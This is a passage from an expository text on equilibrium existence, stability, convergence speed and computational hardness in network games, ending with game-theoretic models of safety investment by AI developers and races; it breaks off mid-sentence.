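Players who overshoot their best responses still reach an equilibrium in reciprocal networks, but not always in networks where influence is weak. In the one-way triangle with δ = 0.9, a player at 1 whose predecessor also chooses 1 has a best response of 0.1. Moving to 0 instead reduces its distance from that best response from 0.9 to 0.1, but if all players overshoot in this way, the original six-move loop returns. Bayer and colleagues conclude that equilibrium analysis may be of questionable value when influence is not reciprocal. Their own convergence results limit this concern to networks in which strong influence runs around a cycle or links are strongly parasitic.

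### A test for stability

In linear games of strategic substitutes, one number decides whether players return to an equilibrium after a small disturbance. Take the network that remains when all idle players and their links are removed, and let λ be its lowest eigenvalue. The equilibrium is stable if

δ · |λ| < 1

and unstable otherwise. Idle players drop out because a small disturbance does not make them want to act, provided that they strictly prefer 0. Yann Bramoullé, Rachel Kranton and Martin D'Amours proved this in 2014 for players who adjust continuously. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, prove it for a process in which chance picks one player at a time to make a best response.

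On the square with δ = 0.6, all four players are active in the symmetric equilibrium. This equilibrium is unstable because the lowest eigenvalue of the square is −2, and 0.6 · 2 = 1.2 exceeds 1. Suppose players 1 and 3, at opposite corners, each raise their action by 0.01. Players 2 and 4 then each lower theirs by 0.6 · 0.02 = 0.012, and players 1 and 3 respond by moving to 0.0144 above equilibrium. This deviation grows by 44% each round until players 2 and 4 are idle.

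In each alternating equilibrium, the two active players are not linked, so λ is 0 and the equilibrium is stable. If an idle player at one corner rises to 0.05, its neighbours' best responses fall only from 1 to 0.97. The idle player would still choose less than 0 if it could, so it returns to 0 and its neighbours return to 1.

The stability test uses only the active players, whereas the condition for a unique equilibrium uses the whole network, so a game can have several stable equilibria at values of δ where the equilibrium in which everyone is active is unstable. Misiak and Dziubiński show that when δ is between about 0.618 and 1, the active players in any stable equilibrium form separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. For players arranged in a line, the number of stable equilibria in this range grows by about 24% with each added player.

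### How long convergence takes

The same eigenvalue sets a limit on speed. With n players, call n successive moves a round, so that each player moves once per round on average. Close to a stable equilibrium, Misiak and Dziubiński show that the distance from it shrinks roughly in proportion to

e^(−(1 − δ|λ|) · rounds)

or faster. Convergence slows down without limit as δ|λ| approaches 1. For two linked players, λ is −1, and reducing the distance to a hundredth of its initial size takes about 44 rounds at δ = 0.9 and about 460 at δ = 0.99. At δ = 1, any two amounts that add up to 1 are an equilibrium, and the process stops as soon as one player has responded to the other.

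The eigenvalues of the whole network do not reliably predict how quickly players reach equilibrium. Misiak and Dziubiński compare a star with four end players to a square with a fifth player who has no links. Both networks have the eigenvalues 2, 0, 0, 0 and −2. In simulations with ten runs for each value of δ, the square is much slower near δ = ½, while the star shows only a small slowdown at a different value of δ. On the square, all four players stay active until δ reaches ½, where δ|λ| equals 1. On the star, the centre becomes idle at δ = ¼, when the four end players together provide as much as it wants. Above that value, the active players have no links to each other, so they do not slow each other's adjustment.

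Play can also appear to have converged long before it has. Consider five players in a row with δ = 0.99. In the only stable equilibrium, players 1, 3 and 5 choose 1 and the other two are idle. Suppose players 2 and 4 start at 1 and everyone else at 0. Player 3 stays idle because both its neighbours are active, so players 1 and 2 adjust as a separate pair, as do players 4 and 5. In each pair, both players slowly approach about 0.5025. At that level, players 2 and 4 reduce player 3's best response by 0.99 · 1.005, or about 0.995, just short of the 1 needed to keep it idle. But while they are still coming down from 1, they do enough to keep player 3 idle for roughly 500 rounds, by the formula for two linked players. Player 3 then starts to act, its neighbours cut back, and the row moves to the stable equilibrium.

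Misiak and Dziubiński call such a late switch a reshuffle. About 21% of 10,000 simulated runs on the row of five converged slowly in this way. They prove that the probability of a long delay is at least 2/25 and that the delay grows without limit as δ approaches 1. One reshuffle can set off another, and by joining copies of the row of five, they construct networks with any number of reshuffles in succession. For every δ between about 0.618 and 1, there is a network in which the expected time to the last switch exceeds any given number of rounds.

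A simulation that stops when nobody wants to change by more than some small amount can stop where no equilibrium exists. Similarly, a group that has been quiet for a long time may not have settled. On random networks of 100 players, the simulations were fast whenever δ was low enough to guarantee a unique equilibrium, but often slow and irregular above that level. In one run with δ = 0.35, on a network where everyone had five neighbours, a player still switched between idle and active after about 300 rounds. These results come from single sampled networks, and there is no general formula for the total time.

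### Mistakes and the choice between equilibria

In the models discussed so far, players who revise move to a best response or towards one. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, study players who sometimes choose the worse action. Their game is a stag hunt, in which a joint task pays off only if others take part. A player who acts earns 1 − θ from each acting neighbour and loses θ for each idle one, where θ is the difficulty of the task. An idle player earns 0. For θ between 0 and 1, everyone acting and nobody acting are both equilibria.

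At each step chance picks one player, who acts with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βD))

where D is its gain from acting. At β = 0 the player tosses a coin, and as β grows it comes closer to always making a best response. Economists call this process log-linear learning. It never settles, but the share of time that players spend in each profile approaches a fixed value, proportional to e^(βP), where P is the game's potential.

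The potential P adds up a contribution from each link: 1 − 2θ if both players act, −θ if only one does, and 0 if neither does. When θ is below ½, every link contributes most if both its players act, so P is highest when everyone acts. When θ is above ½, P is highest when nobody does. The equilibrium the process favours therefore depends only on the difficulty of the task, not on the shape of the network. The favoured action is the one a player would choose if each neighbour were equally likely to act or not.

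More links make the favoured equilibrium more likely. If θ is below ½, adding a link multiplies the term e^(βP) for the profile in which everyone acts by e^(β(1 − 2θ)), and no other profile's term grows by a larger factor. For three players in a row with θ = 0.3 and β = 1, all three act 28% of the time in the long run. Linking the end players, which makes the row a triangle, raises this to 39%. At β = 5 the same link raises it from 92% to 99%. As β increases further, both percentages approach 100% and the difference between them shrinks to zero.

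Wang and colleagues also ask how large β must be for players to spend a given share of time in the favoured equilibrium. If each of N players has K neighbours, that share is at least

[1/(1 + e^(−βK|½ − θ|))]^N

With 14 players and θ = 0.3, this guarantees 95% when β is about 7 if everyone has four neighbours, and about 3.5 if everyone has eight. They conclude that the β required is inversely proportional to K. Their proof establishes this for the β that the guarantee requires, but the β actually needed may be lower and may depend on K differently. For a fixed number of links, they find that spreading them evenly among the players is best if β is small or the network is large, using an approximation for the large-network result.

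These long-run shares do not measure how soon players leave an equilibrium that the process does not favour. Extra links can make them stay longer. Suppose θ = 0.3, β = 5 and nobody acts, although the process favours everyone acting. A player with two neighbours who gets a turn starts to act with a probability of about 5%. For a player with four neighbours, the probability is about 0.25%, because a player who acts loses θ for each idle neighbour.

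## How hard it is to decide whether an equilibrium exists

When no theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium, checking every profile will settle whether one exists, but this is feasible only in small games. If each player has two actions, a game with 30 players has about a billion profiles, and a game with 300 players has more profiles than there are atoms in the observable universe. A practical method must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size, such as n² or n³ for n players.

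Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists, finding one that is known to exist, and finding a good one can differ greatly in difficulty. In the best-shot game with two-way links, a single pass through the players finds an equilibrium. But finding the equilibrium with the most acting players means finding the largest group in which no two players are linked, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that.

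That last problem, the independent set problem, is NP-complete when the question is whether the network contains k players with no links between them. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. A question in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for answering it would give one for every other question in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Whether a game has a pure equilibrium is usually a question in NP, because a computer can check a given profile by testing once for each player whether that player would gain by switching actions.

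### Public goods games with two actions

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games*, study players who each decide whether to contribute to a local public good. If n_i of player i's neighbours contribute, its payoff is

g_i(x_i + n_i) − c_i x_i

where x_i is 1 if player i contributes and 0 otherwise, c_i is its cost, and the benefit g_i never falls when there are more contributors. The player contributes when one more contributor adds more than c_i to its benefit. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete.

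Their proof turns the independent set problem into a game. It starts with any network whose players play the best-shot game and adds a hub player linked to all of them. The hub contributes if at least one but fewer than k of its neighbours do. If the hub contributes, nobody else wants to, so the hub no longer wants to either. The hub must therefore be idle in equilibrium, which requires at least k contributors among the other players, no two of them linked. An equilibrium exists exactly when the original network contains k players of whom no two are linked.

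The result depends on being free to choose the benefit functions. If, for every player, each extra contributor adds less than the one before, the game has strategic substitutes that depend only on the number of contributing neighbours, and an equilibrium always exists. If each adds more than the one before, the game has strategic complements, and an equilibrium also always exists. The hub fits neither case, because the first contributor adds nothing, the second adds 2, the next few add 1 each, and any beyond the k-th add nothing.

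Yu and colleagues also claimed hardness for players with identical payoffs, but Yang and Wang (2021), in *A Refined Study of the Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Games*, found an error in the proof and replaced it. In their version, a player is indifferent between contributing and not contributing when exactly three neighbours contribute, and otherwise prefers not to contribute. It is then an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, and another equilibrium exists if and only if there is a group of players who each have exactly three neighbours in the group. Deciding whether such a group exists is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every question in NP. The new proof depends on players sometimes being indifferent, so it left open the case where they always have a strict preference.

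### From a logic puzzle to a network

Thresholds alone can make the question hard if some players have complements and others have substitutes. Maiti and Dey (2020), in *On Parameterized Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Game*, prove this by starting from an NP-complete logic puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether each statement in a set can be made true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause names three claims, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is false", and holds if at least one of them is correct. Each statement appears in four clauses, twice as true and twice as false.

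Maiti and Dey build a network from a Boolean formula, with one player for each clause and one for each literal (a variable or its negation). They link each variable's player to the player for its negation, and each clause player to the players for the three literals in that clause. Each literal appears in two clauses, so every player has three neighbours. A clause player acts if at least one neighbour acts, and a literal player acts if at most two do.

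In any equilibrium, every clause player acts. If one were idle, its three neighbours would also have to be idle. But each of them would then want to act, because it would have at least one idle neighbour, the clause player.

Each claim player therefore has two acting neighbours among the clauses. It acts if its opposite is idle and stays idle if its opposite acts, so exactly one player in each pair acts. The acting claims give every statement a truth value. Each clause player acts only because at least one of its claims holds, so these values solve the puzzle. Any solution to the puzzle also gives an equilibrium, so deciding whether the game has a pure equilibrium is as hard as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

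A small puzzle has three statements and these four clauses:

- A, B or C is true.
- A is true, or B or C is false.
- B is true, or A or C is false.
- C is true, or A or B is false.

Each clause rules out one of the eight possible combinations of truth values, which leaves four. The corresponding game has ten players and 1,024 profiles, four of which are pure equilibria. A computer finds these immediately, but the theorem is about how the work grows as puzzles get larger.

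The clause players are coordinators and the claim players are anti-coordinators. If each clause player is given two stubborn neighbours who always act, and each claim player two who never act, the network becomes one of conformists, rebels and stubborn players, and its equilibria stay the same. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is therefore NP-complete for those games too. When a simulation of a mixed network fails to settle, the result is hard to interpret partly because no fast general test is known for whether the network has an equilibrium.

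### How the response pattern matters

Suppose now that all players follow the same rule, that links run both ways and that nobody is ever indifferent. Gilboa and Nisan (2022), in *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs*, describe the rule by a pattern of ones and zeros, which gives the best response to zero acting neighbours, one acting neighbour, two and so on. The best-shot game has the pattern 1, 0, 0, 0, …

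Christos Papadimitriou and Binghui Peng had asked about the pattern 0, 1, 0, 0, …, in which a player acts only when exactly one neighbour does. Everyone staying idle is always an equilibrium, so the question is whether another exists. This is easy to decide on simple networks. In a row of players, there is another equilibrium only if the number of players leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. With five players, for example, all but the middle one act. In a ring, the number of players must be divisible by 3. But Gilboa and Nisan prove that the problem is NP-complete for networks in general, and they extend the result to several families of patterns.

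Klimm and Stahlberg add the pattern in which players act if none or exactly k + 1 of their neighbours act, for any k ≥ 1. With k = 1, this is the rule that left a network of six players without an equilibrium. They attach that network to a group of other players, where it rules out an equilibrium if none or exactly two of the group act and has no effect otherwise. By combining such components, they express a logic puzzle in which exactly one claim in each clause must hold.

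| A player acts when | What is known on networks with two-way links |
|---|---|
| At most t neighbours act | An equilibrium always exists, and best responses find one in polynomial time |
| At least t neighbours act | Nobody acting is an equilibrium, and finding the greatest equilibrium is easy |
| An even number of neighbours act | Solving a system of linear equations gives the answer |
| Exactly one neighbour acts | Deciding whether anyone can act in equilibrium is NP-complete |
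| None or exactly k + 1 neighbours act | Deciding existence is NP-complete |
| None act, or a number between two limits, both above 1 | Deciding existence is NP-complete |

In the first two rows, a player's willingness to act changes only once as more neighbours act. In the last three it changes back, so one more acting neighbour can encourage or discourage a player, depending on how many others act. This lets networks represent logical conditions. The even-number rule also changes back, infinitely often, but it is regular enough to solve with algebra. Klimm and Stahlberg point out that deciding whether an equilibrium exists becomes NP-complete if players follow this rule only up to some limit of at least two acting neighbours and never act above it.

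The result in the first row also depends on links being reciprocal. Papadimitriou and Peng showed that when links may run one way, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is hard for nearly every pattern, including that of the best-shot game. The equilibria of that game are then kernels, which some directed networks lack.

### Finding an equilibrium that must exist

For substitutes games that count neighbours, Klimm and Stahlberg show that n players who revise one at a time reach an equilibrium from any starting profile after a number of moves at most proportional to n². This is because each move raises the threshold potential by at least ½, and the potential's highest and lowest values differ by at most 3L + n/2 in a network with L links. The players therefore make at most 6L + n moves, which is 13,000 for 1,000 players with four neighbours on average.

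This bound fails when links have different weights. A player then responds to the total weight of its links to acting neighbours. If the two players on each link give it the same weight, a potential still exists, and so does an equilibrium. But the potential's range grows with the weights, while a move may still raise the potential by only ½. A weight of a trillion has only 13 digits, but it could allow trillions of moves.

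Klimm and Stahlberg prove that finding an equilibrium of the weighted game is PLS-complete. In PLS (polynomial local search) problems, every candidate solution has a score, and the task is to find a candidate that no small change improves. Here the candidates are profiles, the score is the potential, and a small change is a switch by one player. A PLS-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. A solution always exists, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time. The problem is hard only when some weights are very large. If no weight exceeds ten, the potential's range is at most about ten times as large as before, and so is the bound on the number of moves.

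Equilibria are easier to find in games of strategic complements with two actions. If all n players start at the low action and switch up one at a time whenever they gain by it, they reach the least equilibrium in at most n moves. If they start at the high action and switch down in the same way, they reach the greatest equilibrium, also in at most n moves. Both bounds hold even with weighted or one-way links. When players benefit from each other's higher actions, the greatest equilibrium is the best one for everybody, so finding a good equilibrium is no harder than finding any equilibrium.

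Gilboa and Nisan cite a proof that, in public goods games, finding an equilibrium with at least a given number of contributors is NP-complete. Yang and Wang show that finding the strategy profile with the highest total payoff, whether or not it is an equilibrium, is NP-hard, even on bipartite networks in which any two players are at most four links apart.

### Networks on which the question is easy

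Yu and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether a two-action public goods game on a tree, a connected network without cycles, has a pure equilibrium. Its running time is roughly proportional to the number of players times the largest number of neighbours any player has. The algorithm picks one player as the root and works inwards from the ends of the tree. For each player, it records which actions are possible in equilibrium for each action of the next player towards the root. At the root, it checks whether either action is a best response to some possible combination of the neighbours' actions. If so, an equilibrium exists, and the algorithm works back outwards to assign each player an action.

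One of their examples is a row of three players whose costs of contributing are 1, 2 and 3. The first contributor among a player and its neighbours adds 1.5 to the player's benefit, the second adds 3.5 and the third adds 0.5. Player 2 is taken as the root. Player 1 contributes whatever player 2 does, and player 3 does the same as player 2. If player 2 contributes, both neighbours do too, and player 2 would rather stop. If player 2 does not contribute, only player 1 does, and player 2 would rather start. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, and the method shows this without checking all eight profiles.

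Similar methods work on networks that resemble trees, and treewidth measures how close the resemblance is. It is defined by covering the network with overlapping groups of players, arranged in a tree, so that every linked pair shares a group and the groups containing any one player form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, when the groups are chosen to make that size as small as possible. It is 1 for a tree, 2 for a ring and n − 1 for a complete network of n players. Maiti and Dey give a method whose running time grows roughly as the largest number of neighbours any player has, raised to a multiple of the treewidth. The method is fast when the treewidth is small, but they give evidence that every method has an exponent that grows with the treewidth.

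They also have a method for networks with only a few more links than a tree. Each extra link multiplies the running time by at most four, so ten extra links multiply it by at most about a million, which a computer can still manage.

Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is easy on complete networks, despite their large treewidth, because only the total number of contributors matters, and Yu and colleagues check each possible total. The problem remains hard when everyone has at most three neighbours, as the logic puzzle showed, and when everyone is at most two links apart, since the network with the hub has this property.

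### Complements with many actions

With m actions per player, the climb takes at most n(m − 1) moves, which is manageable when m is small. But m can be enormous if the actions are amounts measured to many decimal places, so computer scientists ask whether a faster method exists. They study maps that take a list of k numbers, each between 1 and m, to another such list and never fall when the numbers rise. The task is to find a fixed point by evaluating the map at as few lists as possible. Li, Ma and colleagues note in *Bootstrapping Classical and Quantum Query Lower Bounds for Finding Tarski Fixed Points* (2026) that this is equivalent to finding a pure equilibrium between two players with strategic complements who each choose k such numbers, if the only way to learn about the game is to query best responses.

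Repeated halving finds a fixed point of an increasing map on a single number. If the map sends the midpoint to something higher, the upper half contains a fixed point, so a million possible values take about 20 evaluations. For maps on k numbers, each with m possible values, *Computations and Complexities of Tarski's Fixed Points and Supermodular Games* (Dang, Qi and Ye, 2020) gives a method that runs in polynomial time when k is fixed. It nests the halving and takes on the order of (log₂ m)^k evaluations.

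As recently as April 2026, *The Mystery Deepens* (2026) described understanding of the problem as rather limited. In October, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, showed that for k of at least 3 the number need only be of the order of

5^k · (log m)^⌈log k⌉

where the exponent is log k rounded up. For eight numbers, nested halving has an exponent of 8, and earlier methods had already lowered it to 4. The new method lowers it to 3, and Li and colleagues prove that 3 cannot be improved. The factor 5^k is already about 390,000 for k = 8, however, so the result says more about how the work grows with m than about practical computation.

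Chen and colleagues also prove that the exponent must grow in proportion to log k, so no method that only evaluates the map can be polynomial in both k and log m. A method that also uses the formula for the payoffs might still be polynomial. In *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*, Etessami and Papadimitriou (2019) show that when a compact description of the map is available, the problem lies in both PLS and PPAD, a class that includes finding mixed equilibria. Few researchers expect a PLS-complete problem to lie in PPAD, so finding an equilibrium under complements is probably easier than finding one in the weighted substitutes game.

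Deciding whether the equilibrium is unique can be harder. When there are few actions, one can iterate best responses upward from the lowest profile and downward from the highest, then check whether both reach the same profile. When there are very many actions, this can take too long, and Dang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a monotone map has a unique fixed point is co-NP-hard. A polynomial-time method would therefore yield one for every problem in NP.

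### Listing every equilibrium

Federico Echenique published a method in 2007 for finding all the pure equilibria of a finite game with strategic complements. It starts from the least equilibrium, forces one player up by one action, and lets the others move up in response, with nobody allowed to move back down. If this process stops at a profile from which nobody wants to move down, that profile is an equilibrium. Whether or not it is, the method then forces another move up from there, trying every choice of player at each stage.

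In the network of two linked triangles, where players act if at least two neighbours do, nobody acts in the least equilibrium. If we force player 1 to act, nobody else joins and player 1 would rather stop, so this is not an equilibrium. If we also force player 2, player 3 joins, and the three of them acting is an equilibrium. If we then force players 4 and 5, player 6 joins, which gives the equilibrium in which everybody acts. Other choices of whom to force lead to the equilibrium in which only the second triangle acts.

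This search finds every equilibrium. If the current profile is below some equilibrium e, at least one player has a lower action than in e. Forcing that player up by one action keeps the profile no higher than e, and so does the climb that follows. Repeating this eventually reaches e. However, the chain of m triangles has 2^m equilibria, so no method can list them all in polynomial time.

### Does hardness weaken the prediction?

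Maiti and Dey write that NP-completeness casts doubt on the predictive power of pure equilibria in these games. Suppose that players followed some simple rule for adjusting their actions and, on every network with a pure equilibrium, reached one in polynomially many steps. A computer could then decide whether an equilibrium exists by simulating the players and checking whether they reach an equilibrium within that many steps. If there is no fast way to decide existence, then no such rule exists, whether best response or something cleverer, and on some networks players will take extremely long to reach an equilibrium even though one exists.

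The proofs show that the problem is hard for some networks in an infinite family, but not how common those networks are. They use networks built to encode logic puzzles, and there is no reason to expect actual groups of farmers or firms to be arranged that way. A game with 20 players and two actions each has about a million profiles, so a computer can check them all even if the game belongs to a hard family. It is also easy to check whether current behaviour is an equilibrium, since that involves only one profile.

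Yu and colleagues simulated public goods games on a Facebook network with about 4,000 people and 88,000 links. They mixed players whose extra benefit rises with the number of contributors and players whose extra benefit falls, and ran 1,000 games for each mixture. A search based on best responses always found an exact equilibrium when all players were of one kind. In mixed populations, it usually found profiles in which no player could gain much by switching. Even in the worst cases, the possible gain was below 0.02, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. If switching takes any effort, such a profile may predict behaviour as well as an exact equilibrium. But people in this network have 43 neighbours on average, and the benefit functions are smooth, so one neighbour's choice usually matters little. The simulations do not show that near-equilibria are as easy to find when players have three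 neighbours and each one can be decisive.

Another response to this hardness is to weaken the prediction. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) describes a class of network games that always have a profile in which no player plays a worst response, even though deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete once players have 28 or more actions. With 28 actions, this prediction is much looser than pure equilibrium. With only two actions and no indifference, avoiding the worst response means playing the best one, so the weaker concept does not avoid the hardness of two-action games.

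Computational hardness therefore gives the most reason to doubt the equilibrium prediction in large networks that mix complements with substitutes, or in which players' willingness to act rises and falls more than once. In games of complements with few actions, and in games of substitutes where all neighbours count equally and links run both ways, short sequences of best responses lead to an equilibrium, so hardness is no reason to distrust the prediction.

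## Safety investment by AI developers as a network game

Before any existence theorem applies to AI developers, a modeller has to specify four things:

- Who the players are. They may be the few companies that train the most capable models, or one such company and the firms that build products on its model.
- What the action is. Letting outside evaluators test a model is a yes-or-no choice, while the share of computing power that goes to safety research is an amount.
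- Who affects whom. Three developers who all respond to each other form a triangle, so Neary's guarantee for bipartite networks does not cover them. A small developer may also depend on a large one that ignores it.
- How one developer's safety work changes another's incentive to do the same. This is separate from whether the work helps or harms the other developer.

The fourth is the hardest to settle, because "safety work" covers activities with opposite signs.

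### Two developers and four kinds of care

Suppose two developers each decide whether to do safety research that both can use, and a disaster would cost each of them 100. The chance of disaster is 40% if neither does the research, 20% if one does and 10% if both do. Doing the research therefore reduces a developer's expected loss by 20 if the other doesn't do it, but by only 10 if the other does. If the research costs 15, exactly one developer does it in any pure-strategy equilibrium.

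In the second case, care means protecting one's own system. A careless developer's system fails with probability 40%, a careful developer's never fails, and any failure is a disaster for both. If the rival is careless, care raises a developer's chance of escaping disaster from 36% to 60%, which is worth 24. If the rival is careful, it raises the chance from 60% to 100%, which is worth 40. Care is worth less when the rival is careless because the rival may cause a disaster anyway. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal introduced such games in 2003 and called them "interdependent security" games. One of their examples is an airline that screens its own baggage but also carries bags transferred from other airlines.

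The third case is a safety certificate that costs a developer 10 and earns it 25 only if both developers adopt it. In the fourth case, a race, a developer that slows down avoids accident losses of 40. It gives up a lead worth 30 if its rival is cautious, and loses 50 if its rival is fast, because it falls behind and investors leave.

| What care means | Gain if the rival is careless | Gain if the rival is careful | Incentives | Who is careful in a pure equilibrium |
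|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research that both can use | 20 − 15 = 5 | 10 − 15 = −5 | Substitutes | Exactly one |
| Protecting one's own system, at a cost of 30 | 24 − 30 = −6 | 40 − 30 = 10 | Complements | Both or neither |
| Adopting a common certificate | 0 − 10 = −10 | 25 − 10 = 15 | Complements | Both or neither |
| Slowing down in a race | 40 − 50 = −10 | 40 − 30 = 10 | Complements | Both or neither |

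In the race, safety investments are strategic complements only because a developer loses more by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead. If two equal developers divided a fixed market, one's gain from being ahead would equal the other's loss from being behind. A developer would then lose the same amount by being cautious, whatever its rival did.

Safety investment can also be a strategic substitute for one developer and a strategic complement for the other. If one developer has the gains in the first row and the other has those in the second, the first wants to be careful only when its rival is not, and the second only when its rival is. Their best responses follow the same pattern as in matching pennies, so there is no pure-strategy equilibrium.

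### A model provider and the firms that use its model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a company that provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The provider first chooses how much safety data to train on, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. Each firm then chooses how much safety data of its own to add, and finally the firms choose how much to sell. Everyone knows the outcome of each stage before the next begins.

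Let n be the provider's safety data, with the model's baseline safety counted as one unit, and let k be the data a firm adds. The firm's total level of safety is k + n^ρ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the provider's data transfers to the firm's task. Accidents raise the firm's unit cost by b divided by this total to the power β. If A measures how strongly profit responds to unit cost, and each unit of data costs λ, the firm chooses k to maximise

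−A·b/(k + n^ρ)^β − λk

Extra data stops being worth its cost when the total reaches k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)). The firm therefore adds

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Suppose k_m is 10 and ρ is ½. If the provider invests 25, it contributes 5 to each firm's total, and each firm adds 5. If the provider invests 64, it contributes 8 and each firm adds 2, so the total is still 10. The total rises above 10 only when the provider contributes more than 10, and firms then add nothing. The provider's investment and the firms' are therefore substitutes.

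The firms' investments do not affect each other. This follows from an approximation that is valid when the model changes the firms' costs only slightly. Tsoy notes that the approximation may fail in fast-changing industries.

Firms still compete through sales, which raises their investment. A firm with a safer model has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, whose losses it ignores. With five firms, β = 1 and moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the formulas give a k_m about 53% above the level that maximises total industry profit but about 3% below the level that maximises market welfare, which also counts consumers' benefits from the product. If similarity rises to 0.8, k_m also exceeds the welfare-maximising level, by about 9%.

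The provider may invest too little, because the fee gives it only part of its investment's value to the firms. If ρ is ½ and the provider has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, it chooses a quarter of the investment level that would maximise industry profit, as long as firms still add data of their own at both levels.

These comparisons do not show that firms make their products safer than society would want, because Tsoy leaves catastrophes out of the model and market welfare omits consumer harm that firms do not pay for.

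### A safety floor that lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a less reassuring result in a game between one general-purpose developer and one specialist who adapts its model. The two players first agree on how to split revenue. The developer then chooses the model's level of safety, which the specialist can raise. In their main example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each player's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

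If the developer and the specialist split revenue equally, each adds 0.25 to safety, for a final level of 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.49. The developer can add nothing and let the specialist meet the requirement alone. The specialist then spends about 0.240 and receives 0.245 in revenue, which is slightly better than leaving the market. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the final level of safety falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that, however the two share revenue, some floor below the unregulated level has this effect, as long as each gets some of the revenue.

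Tsoy finds no such effect and points to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. Laufer and colleagues do include bargaining, but the players bargain before either invests.

The cost assumption matters because it determines what happens if the provider does less and there is no floor. In Tsoy's model, firms that add data make up the whole shortfall, so a floor below k_m gives the provider no new opportunity to shift work to them. In the other model, the specialist adds 0.25 without a floor, whatever the developer does. If the developer added nothing, safety would stop at 0.25. The floor creates the substitution that the developer exploits, because it forces the specialist to raise safety to 0.49.

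The timing of bargaining also matters. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after it invests, and investing less leaves each firm with a less valuable product or a larger safety bill. In the other model, revenue shares are agreed before the developer invests, so a developer that invests less keeps its share while the specialist's costs rise.

Laufer and colleagues also show that floors on both players can help. If the developer must bring safety to 0.5 and the specialist must bring it to 1, each adds 0.5. Each then earns 0.25, compared with 0.1875 before, and safety doubles. Both gain when neither can cut back, because each player's investment raises the other's revenue.

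### What moving in sequence changes

If players in a finite game move one at a time and see all earlier moves, a pure equilibrium always exists. The last player has a best response to every situation it might face. The player before it can predict that response and choose accordingly, and the same reasoning extends back to the first player. A strategy here is a plan for every situation, and the plans constructed this way are best responses to each other.

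Even Neary's triangle has such an equilibrium. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 move in that order, and staying idle is always worth 0. Player 3 does the opposite of player 2, and player 2 does the opposite of player 1. If player 1 acts, player 2 stays idle and player 3 acts, which leaves player 1 with a payoff of −0.5. Player 1 therefore stays idle, player 2 acts and player 3 stays idle.

Player 1 would now gain 0.5 by starting to act if the others' actions stayed the same. The outcome is therefore not a pure equilibrium of the original game, and it lasts only if player 1 cannot revise its choice. An AI provider that trains a model before its customers build on it may be committed in this way for a time, but a provider that can retrain the model every few months is not.

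Working backwards needs more care when actions are continuous, because a small change by an early player can make a later player's response jump. In the game with the floor, for example, a specialist who expects to lose money leaves the market altogether. Players may also move at the same time within a stage, as Tsoy's firms do when they set quantities. That stage then needs its own equilibrium, which exists in Tsoy's model.

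### Signs in race models

Writers on AI races often describe safety as a strategic complement. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the developer with the highest score wins, and its level of safety determines whether it then avoids disaster. Cutting safety raises a developer's chance of winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and says that such cuts also encourage competitors to cut their own safety. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), such a race could continue until winning is barely worthwhile.

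A developer that cuts safety harms a rival that falls behind, but whether this also increases the rival's gain from cutting safety depends on the payoffs. *To regulate or not* (2019) studies a race in which, in each round, two developers share a market in proportion to their speed. Suppose the market is worth 4, safety costs 1 and an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. Against a safe rival, a developer earns 1 if safe and 2.4 if unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 0.6 if safe and 2 if unsafe. It gains 1.4 from being unsafe in both cases, so within a round the developers' safety choices are neither strict complements nor strict substitutes.

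In the model, unsafe developers can also be exposed, in which case they sell nothing. Suppose each unsafe developer independently has a 50% chance of exposure. A developer then loses 0.2 by being safe if its rival is safe, but gains 0.3 if its rival is unsafe, because it gets the whole market if the rival is exposed. Safety choices within the round therefore become strategic substitutes, and exactly one developer is safe in equilibrium. If the chance of exposure exceeds about 58%, both developers are safe. The full race also includes later rounds and a prize for finishing first, which can change the signs of these gains and losses.

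*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this game on networks of developers. In the model, unsafe behaviour is less common when a few developers have very many links than when all developers interact with each other or all have the same number of neighbours. Developers imitate successful neighbours instead of choosing best responses, so the result describes which behaviour spreads and does not establish a pure equilibrium.

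### When restraint by one developer slows the others

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives an explicit condition for the sign. Each of N developers chooses what share of its computing power goes to making models more capable. A higher share brings it to a highly advanced AI sooner and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize Π. But it also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every developer's value, including an amount B that each would otherwise keep whether or not it won. Starting from equal shares, a small slowdown by one developer makes the others slow down if

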